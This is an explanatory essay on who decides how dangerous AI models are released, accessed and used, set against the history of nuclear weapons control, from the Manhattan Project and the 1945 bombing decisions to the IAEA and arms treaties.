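# Who Decides How Dangerous AI Is Used, and What Nuclear Control Can Teach

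## Deployment decisions and nuclear control: the background

A deployment decision is a decision to release a dangerous technology, give someone access to it, or use it for a particular purpose. The people who build the technology often have little say in these decisions. Physicists and engineers made the atomic bomb, and the US government decided to drop it on two cities. Today a few private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, while customers, governments and sometimes anyone with enough computers decide what to use them for.

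People who ask how to govern these decisions often look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both proposed an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. But Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, object that a nuclear weapon requires special physical materials, whereas AI is essentially software and very hard to contain.

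### Release, access and use

Release is the decision whether a technology goes beyond its makers, and in what form. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its R1 model online for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes R1's performance as comparable on a number of tests to that of o1, an OpenAI model that the public could not download. In the nuclear case, the US War Department released the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Readers of the Smyth Report gained knowledge but still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to make it, whereas people who downloaded R1 had the working model.

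Access is the decision about who may have the technology, and on what terms. A developer that sells a model over the internet grants access to each customer separately and can close an account. The nuclear counterpart is Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries from the 1950s. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker on nuclear risk writing in the magazine Asterisk, notes that this trade sped up the spread of plants capable of making bomb fuel. The United States intended the facilities for peaceful use, but some recipients kept open the option of building weapons.

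Use is what someone does with a technology once they have access to it. A company may use a model for a customer-service chatbot, and an army may use the same model for work on intelligence reports. The dispute between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of War was about conditions on use. Some users are people no developer would have chosen. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The clearest nuclear example of a decision about use is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

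A choice at one level can settle the others. A developer that publishes a model for download gives everyone access and gives up most of its say over use. It could keep deciding both access and use if it kept the model on its own machines.

The word "deploy" often has a narrower meaning in law. Under *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced models, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is testing. The term therefore excludes a developer's own use of an unreleased model, although that is also a decision about use. The law addresses internal use separately, by requiring large developers to regularly send a state office a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk it poses.

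### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer or working code. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it gets one wrong, so the developer does not write the rules by hand. The numbers that represent these strengths are called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

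Compute is the specialised chips and computer time needed to train and run a model. The first stage of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of computer files that cost next to nothing to copy, which causes most of the difficulty of controlling AI after release.

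A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California based its on compute. Its law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than that amount. Under the law's wording, those models are not frontier models. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the reports the law requires for each new frontier model would not cover models below it. California's Department of Technology must review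 the definition every year, starting by January 2027, and advise the legislature whether and how to update it.

A usage policy is a developer's set of contractual rules on what customers may do with its model. California requires frontier developers to publish any general restrictions on use when they deploy a new frontier model, but lets them decide what those restrictions are.

Developers can open a model to different degrees. Some models are used only inside the company. Others are available only through an application such as a chatbot, or through an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. People often call such models "open source", but the developer has usually withheld the training data and code.

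Unless a developer releases a model's weights, customers send text to the model and receive text back, but never have a copy of it. The developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. When someone downloads a model, they get a complete, independent copy. Websites that host models can take their copies down, which is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved the files can keep running them or post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies. A downloaded model includes any safeguards its developer trained into it, but a determined user can remove them with further training and share the altered version.

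*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional. A company can open a closed model later but cannot close one it has already opened. The paper adds that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

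Weights can also get out without anyone deciding to release them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but thought current security might be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A rival can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Keeping the weights secret therefore slows the spread of a capability but does not fully prevent it.

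### The means of control

There are five ways to control a deployment: possession, law, contract, technical design, and the supply of parts or updates. The table shows who usually has each kind of control.

| Means | Developers | Governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Hold the weights of closed models | Hold nuclear weapons; mostly buy AI from developers | Hold neither |
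| Law | Must obey it | Make it and enforce it | Have the powers that states grant them by treaty |
| Contract | Write usage policies and licences | Bargain over terms as buyers | Make inspection agreements with states |
| Technical design | Train models to refuse requests; filter and monitor use | Set technical requirements; put locks on their own weapons | Place seals and cameras at nuclear sites |
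| Supply of parts or updates | Provide repairs, new versions and the hosted service | Restrict exports of chips and nuclear goods | Help exporting states to agree common rules |

Possession is the most dependable of these, because the holder can refuse without first persuading a court or a customer. International bodies have almost none of it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear activities, was never adopted.

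A law can bind people who never signed an agreement, but only within the lawmaker's authority and only as far as the lawmaker chooses. California, for example, can require a developer to account for the risk that a criminal misuses its model, but the state chose to exclude the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

A contract restrains people who download a model even less than it restrains paying customers. A developer can close a customer's account, but someone who has downloaded the model is bound only by a licence, and the developer may never find out if they break it. Technical safeguards have the advantage of working on people who have agreed to nothing, but they last only until those people can alter them. A programmer with a model's weights can train away its refusals much more easily than a soldier can remove the lock from a nuclear warhead.

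Restricting supplies controls weapons slowly, and it works better on nuclear weapons than on AI models. Many warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half in about twelve years, so a state's arsenal gradually degrades if it can't get new tritium. A copied model needs chips to run, and newer models will overtake it, but its own capabilities do not decline over time.

A developer that hosts its own model can use every means in the table except law. Tse and colleagues write that such a company can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. A developer that releases the model's weights openly gives up all three abilities at once.

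### The four parts of nuclear control

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Robichaud's main explanation for the difference is that the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances, sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons all encouraged that decision. The formal system of control operates within this wider politics and has four parts: national command over weapons, controls on supply, treaties with inspections, and limits between rivals.

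National command is the set of rules on who may order a weapon's use. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his express authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put weapons production under a civilian commission. The US president still has sole authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. From the early 1960s the United States also fitted weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. These rules and locks are meant to ensure that the weapons work when the president orders their use and at no other time.

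Supply controls keep the ingredients of a bomb away from states that do not have one. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Afina and Lewis stress that these materials give off distinctive signatures, so inspectors can detect even tiny traces. In 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device, exporting countries adopted a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect their use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began the same year, sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports, and its members write these guidelines into their own laws.

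Treaties with inspections let states check on one another's promises. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that it stays peaceful. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states have promised not to acquire the bomb and to accept such checks. The agency uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to look for any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards depend on consent, since under a basic agreement the state itself declares which sites and materials the inspectors will see. Stricter rules, introduced after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, apply only in the 140 or so states that have accepted them. Afina and Lewis call the agency extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, but Robichaud also counts secret plutonium work in Romania and North Korea as failures and thinks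 that a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed.

Limits between rivals restrain states that already have the bomb. They are meant to slow arms races and make a surprise attack less tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to cap their long-range missile launchers and missile defences, and in 1987 to scrap a whole class of shorter-range missiles. Treaties to reduce long-range weapons followed from 1991, and the last of them, New START of 2010, expired in February 2026. Robichaud considers these limits the less successful side of nuclear control: the two countries still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

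### The main AI actors in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and their best models perform similarly. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that combines many tests. Google's best model and another from Anthropic were tied just behind them. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead.

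Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are major suppliers of open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a model closed because of its hacking ability can expect a similarly capable model to be free to download within a year.

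How capable the models appear depends a good deal on the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research itself are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

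Governments both regulate AI companies and buy from them. The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses AI. Some proposals for restraint come from the developers. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits on the power of their models, measured partly by how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, and each would hold itself to its own commitment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures, and named three drawbacks of using compression as a limit.

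## How to test whether a nuclear comparison holds

Sam Altman has proposed both the IAEA and, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as models for AI. The NRC regulates nuclear plants inside one country. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would need a treaty and the consent of every state it inspected, while one modeled on the NRC would need only an act of Congress. Someone who says that AI needs "nuclear-style" regulation could mean either, so we can't judge the comparison until we know which one they mean.

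A reader can test a nuclear comparison in four steps:

1. Name the exact nuclear institution or episode. "The nuclear regime" is too broad. "The Baruch Plan of 1946" is narrow enough.
2. State the conditions that made it work or fail.
3. Check whether each condition is present for AI, and note the date of the check.
4. Decide whether to copy, adapt or reject the arrangement. Copy it if every condition it depended on is present. Adapt it if something else could do the work of a missing condition. Reject it if nothing could.

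Finding the conditions is the hardest part, because nobody can rerun the 1940s without the Cold War to see whether international control would have succeeded. It helps to compare a failure with a success, as Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues did with the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make America's lead permanent. The treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. If they are right, one condition for such a treaty is that the leading powers all expect to gain from restraint. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because the major powers do not yet agree on what a stable balance would look like.

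The date of the check matters because AI changes fast. In September 2024, Klyman and Piliero listed light regulation as one of the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. A year later, California passed its law on frontier developers. Hatz suggests the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

An arrangement adapted from nuclear control has to be tested again, because it assumes that the substitute will work as the original did. For example, some researchers would control advanced chips in place of uranium, and they have to show that chips are scarce and traceable enough to do the same job.

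### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz's review of 43 works is the fullest survey of how people have used the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, pairing terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace" with "artificial intelligence". Hatz then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of qualifying works for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI such as weapons.

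These rules exclude any critic who dismissed the comparison in general terms and recommended nothing. Most of the 43 had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying for this purpose, so the fact that they found it useful is only weak evidence that a legislator would.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, including the first attempts to control it
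- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. They borrow from the rules for nuclear power plants, such as requiring operators to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold or holding them liable for accidents. The optimism seems reasonable because a government already has legal authority over companies on its own territory, which is an important condition for such rules. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue for starting with domestic control of AI, which they consider both harder and more urgent than an international framework. They think the same was true of nuclear weapons.

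Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against critics who say the two are too different for it to be useful. Hatz argues that researchers use it to borrow concepts, draw warnings, and widen the range of options people take seriously, and that none of these purposes requires the two to be closely alike.

Borrowing concepts from nuclear history requires less similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than other uses of the comparison do. Stafford and colleagues, whose work is in the review, modeled a technology race this way. From nuclear arms races they took the security dilemma, in which a state balances its own power against the risk of catastrophe. From patent races they took uncertainty and the rewards of coming first. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. That result depends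 on the model's assumptions about AI, not on the history of nuclear weapons.

But a borrowed concept becomes a policy proposal once someone recommends acting on it. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in reply. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it requires. Nuclear deterrence relied on each side knowing that the other's missiles would survive a first strike. The AI version would require a government to know in time that a rival was close to a dangerous system, and to be able to disable it. Anyone who recommends the policy has to show that governments could do both.

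Hatz's reply fits only one of two kinds of warning. Someone who warns that a plan for AI will fail as the Baruch Plan did has to show that the same cause is at work, for instance that rivals would see the plan as a way to lock in one country's lead. A warning that a successful nuclear arrangement will not work for AI is easier to support, because it only requires finding one necessary condition that AI lacks.

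Nuclear history also widens the range of options. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, and in 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz argues that these examples make it legitimate to discuss equally ambitious ideas for AI, such as an international monopoly over compute. The examples do show that serious people once considered such plans, but governments never carried any of them out, so they give no reason to expect success.

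Hatz's reply is a good defence of research. In policy, it supports advice against a plan better than advice in favour of one. Anyone who wants to set up an agency, sign a treaty or fund a programme on a nuclear model still has to answer the critics on each condition.

### The recurring differences

The same few differences recur in this literature. The table lists five, with the nuclear arrangements that each makes hardest to copy.

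| Difference | Explanation | Hardest to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Physical material against copyable software | A bomb needs scarce, detectable uranium or plutonium; anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing | Supply controls and inspections |
| State against private ownership | The US government owned the first bombs; companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them | Presidential command and military secrecy |
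| One destructive use against many uses | A warhead can only destroy or threaten; one AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent | Bans on possession |
| Threshold against gradual capability | A state either has a working bomb or does not; models improve by degrees, with no agreed danger point | Treaties that separate states with the bomb from states without it |
| Visible shock against disputed risk | Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb did; experts still disagree about how much harm AI could do | Agreements that need wide political support |

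None of these differences is absolute. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they concede that advanced AI also depends on a finite physical input, chips. They object that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but once a developer has trained and released a model, downloads are much harder to stop. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium and plutonium, but that governments cannot keep it from others as easily.

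Peaceful and military nuclear work overlap more than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They describe enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium as processes with no peaceful purpose. But a centrifuge plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb fuel, and several countries have extracted plutonium for use in civilian reactors. The IAEA inspects civilian sites because of this overlap. Still, inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Nobody has a comparable measurement for distinguishing an AI model that helps chemists find drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, since one model may do both.

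Private ownership is a bigger difference. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Private contractors also profited from nuclear weapons, but they could not choose to sell warheads to other buyers. *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project* (Tooze 2026), a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington on alert so that the money kept coming.

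Critics who stress that AI has had no Hiroshima may overestimate how much a shock helps states agree. Hiroshima gave governments a common picture of the danger, yet they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan the following year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. The lack of a comparable AI disaster therefore cannot be the whole reason states have not agreed on AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war, because the harm would be slower and less certain. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

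Critics of the nuclear analogy make their strongest case on public release. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes a recent Foreign Affairs essay whose two writers see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful, general capability that the public can use and improve. Even the Smyth Report did not give its readers a working weapon. This objection counts heavily against nuclear models for releasing AI, but it matters much less for a question such as who in a government may order the use of a system it already has.

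Klyman and Piliero prefer to model AI agreements on those that limit what states do rather than what they possess. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their countries would not steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning to hack. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres by ships, whatever technology the ships carried. These analogies need the same test as nuclear ones. Each navy could see what the other's ships were doing, but a promise about hacking is much harder to check, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar US-Chinese promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, which would probably be hard to check, like the hacking pledge.

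Some defenders of the comparison make narrower claims that hold up better. In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggests that the closest parallel to AI may be the first years of the Cold War, when several powerful technologies together forced states to rethink their security. This parallel does not require AI to resemble a warhead. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looks to the atomic bomb to explain why people keep building something they believe could destroy civilisation, and finds arguments much like those of today's AI developers. Because that comparison is about the builders' reasoning, the ease of copying software has little effect on it. The profit motive does affect it, because it applies to AI companies but did not apply to the wartime physicists.

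### A Manhattan Project for AI

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal is the first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

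The Commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither action would make the government the owner of the resulting AI, so the proposal describes a large purchasing programme, despite its name. In the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), a recommendation on competition with China in advanced technology appears only in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it takes the idea further.

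Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase more loosely. On 28 February 2025 he called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the original project enriched uranium. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside him, and scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out AI models on research problems, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. According to the WPLN radio report *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, Wright said the United States had to win this race as it had won the first. He also announced plans to promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. Tooze notes that the Trump White House has also linked its Genesis AI initiative to the Manhattan Project, and thinks such references are meant to sound urgent, tragic and reassuring all at once.

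The wartime project succeeded under particular conditions. It had public money for something no investor would fund, a single customer, a fixed goal and strict secrecy. Its leaders also believed they were racing Germany.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. In its peak year it took about 0.4% of US economic output, a share that would be roughly $120 billion today. Most of the money paid for factories to make uranium and plutonium, which private investors had no reason to build because nobody could sell the product. But AI companies can attract investors. Tooze describes how technology firms first paid for AI from their large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race grew more expensive. Public money could speed up or steer AI development, but AI does not face the shortage of private investment that made a state programme necessary in 1942.

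The wartime project also had only one customer, the Army, which set the requirement, paid for the work and took delivery. AI companies sell the same models to businesses, governments and the public. A DX rating would give government orders priority for chips or data centres, but suppliers could still serve everyone else. Congress could require companies to supply only the government, but it would then have to replace the income from their other customers.

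The Manhattan Project aimed to build a working bomb, and the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 showed that it had succeeded. The Commission's goal is much less clear. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" across all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The Commission does not name a test that would show whether AGI had been built, so officials could keep funding the race indefinitely or declare victory whenever it suited them.

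Secrecy worked badly even in the 1940s. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, documents how Soviet spies got through the project's security, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Ord argues that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research just before the decisive step. AI companies also have a commercial reason to let customers use their models, and competitors can learn from the models' answers. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy also suppressed the scientists' dissent.

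The race with Germany to build an atomic bomb turned out to be largely imaginary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. His armaments chief and the physicists in the German programme expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans continued without knowing this. Today's race has a stronger basis, because China's AI companies are real and visible competitors. But their strength does not prove that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to reach AGI. A US programme built for racing would need a way to find out whether it is, and a rule for slowing down if it is not.

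Gibbons identifies three critically under-analysed parts of the nuclear analogy: the Manhattan Project framing, command and control, and safety. She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the US government needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A programme whose stated purpose is racing would tend to reduce that time.

The Manhattan Project fails the test as a model for organising AI development in general. AI has no single customer or fixed goal, the work would probably not stay secret, and a lack of money is not the main obstacle. A government could adapt the model for a smaller project, such as building one specified system for its own use, with an agreed test of success and a date for reviewing whether the threat still justifies the work.

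Ownership would matter even in a smaller programme. The government owned the bombs that the Manhattan Project built, so the president had the authority to decide whether to use them. Under the Commission's plan, companies could receive public money to build AGI and still decide who gets to use it, unless their contracts prevented it.

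## Finding who holds the decision: the atomic scientists of 1945

The US government owned the first atomic bombs, but several people and committees within it helped decide how to use them, as did the British government. The physicists who built the bomb tried to influence most of these decision-makers. Enough records survive to distinguish those who could have changed the outcome from those who could only offer an opinion.

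### Who had a say

Britain had the clearest formal right to object. On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their atomic projects, on terms set out in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties. In return for American production, Churchill let the US president decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits.

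Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb almost as a formality. Field Marshal Wilson, its military representative in Washington, warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon three days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Nobody had yet tested a bomb. Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that the consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

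Historians disagree about whether a British refusal would have mattered. In their official histories, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing argue that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted. Hymans replies that Churchill made sure nobody in London could object by refusing to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff. When Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, asked him to tell more people, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who succeeded him as prime minister in late July, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. In practice the British veto belonged to Churchill alone, and since he never tried to use it, we can't tell whether the Americans would have respected it.

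In Washington, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was the president's main adviser. In May 1945 he set up the Interim Committee. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) gives the committee's official task as studying wartime controls and publicity and recommending postwar policy and legislation. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the committee's members, including the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and the future secretary of state James Byrnes. Four physicists from the project, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the committee as a Scientific Panel.

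On 1 June the committee agreed to Byrnes's proposal that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The committee's log, quoted in doc.surf's *Interim Committee*, describes the final choice of target as "essentially a military decision". The committee was only advising Stimson, who could ignore it. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind and urged on 27 June that Japan get two or three days' warning, but this did not change the outcome.

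Another group, the Target Committee, had already started choosing targets. Its officers and scientists met in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. According to Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), they looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that would probably not be bombed before August. They recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the Kokura arsenal, in that order. They also agreed that any small military target should be inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed. The scientists at the meeting therefore had real influence over how the army would use the bomb, although nobody had asked them whether the army should use it.

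Stimson overruled the committee on Kyoto. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying the old capital might turn the Japanese towards the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had wanted Kyoto as the first target. In an interview from about 1963, which Wellerstein presents in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Groves still regarded Stimson's action as "interference".

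The order to bomb Japan went out on 25 July. In *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, General Handy (1945), the acting chief of staff, told the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. Further bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Handy cited the approval of Stimson and of General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, but not the president's. Groves drafted the order. According to the introduction to *Official Bombing Order* (1945), Truman approved it at the Potsdam conference in Germany.

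The U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note* quotes a passage Truman wrote later, saying that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. In his memoirs, Groves described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. The order's wording fits Groves's account better, because it allowed the air force to drop a second bomb without asking anyone.

Truman may not have known this. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram giving the expected dates for two bombs of the tested, plutonium type, about 6 August and about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Wellerstein doubts that Truman expected two bombs in quick succession. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks this was an honest mistake, but acknowledges that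 most scholars disagree.

Truman took closer control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves (1945) told Marshall in a memo that manufacture was four days ahead of schedule and that the next bomb should be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, recorded in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

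Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, contrast this memo with the open-ended order of July. Under the July order, atomic bombing would continue unless someone stopped it, but after 10 August it would resume only if Truman ordered it. He was still weighing a third attack hours before he received Japan's surrender, according to the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

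### What the scientists tried

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest attempt and reached the most powerful people. He had escaped from occupied Europe in 1943, and he wanted Britain and America to start work on international control before anyone used the bomb. Hymans shows from British archives that Anderson and other senior officials shared Bohr's concern, coached him and arranged his meetings, although historians often describe him as acting alone. Anderson had himself already urged international control on Churchill in March 1944, arguing that the alternative was an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Churchill turned him down.

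Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. Churchill kept interrupting to talk to his science adviser about other things, and at the end told Bohr that he would be honoured to get a letter from him, "but not about politics". Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic when he met Bohr on 26 August. But in September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and wrote a note rejecting any international agreement on the bomb's "control and use". In it they also wrote that they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan, and they ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

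That note, which recorded Roosevelt's views on using the bomb, was kept so secret that American officials had no authenticated copy after he died. According to the U.S. State Department, Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. In the summer of 1945, British officials decided to keep Bohr in London until the bombing was over, and blamed the delay on trouble finding him a flight.

The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on producing plutonium. Compton briefed its staff on the Interim Committee's findings on 2 June. Within nine days a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Franck's committee argued that America could not keep its monopoly by secrecy or by buying up uranium, since other countries' scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union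 probably had ore of its own. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

Franck and colleagues concluded that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then refused an ultimatum, America might still use the bomb, provided the United Nations and the American public approved. They also argued that anyone who thought international control was hopeless should want to delay even a demonstration, because demonstrating the bomb would start the arms race sooner. They admitted, however, that continuing to develop the bomb in secret could itself make other nations distrustful.

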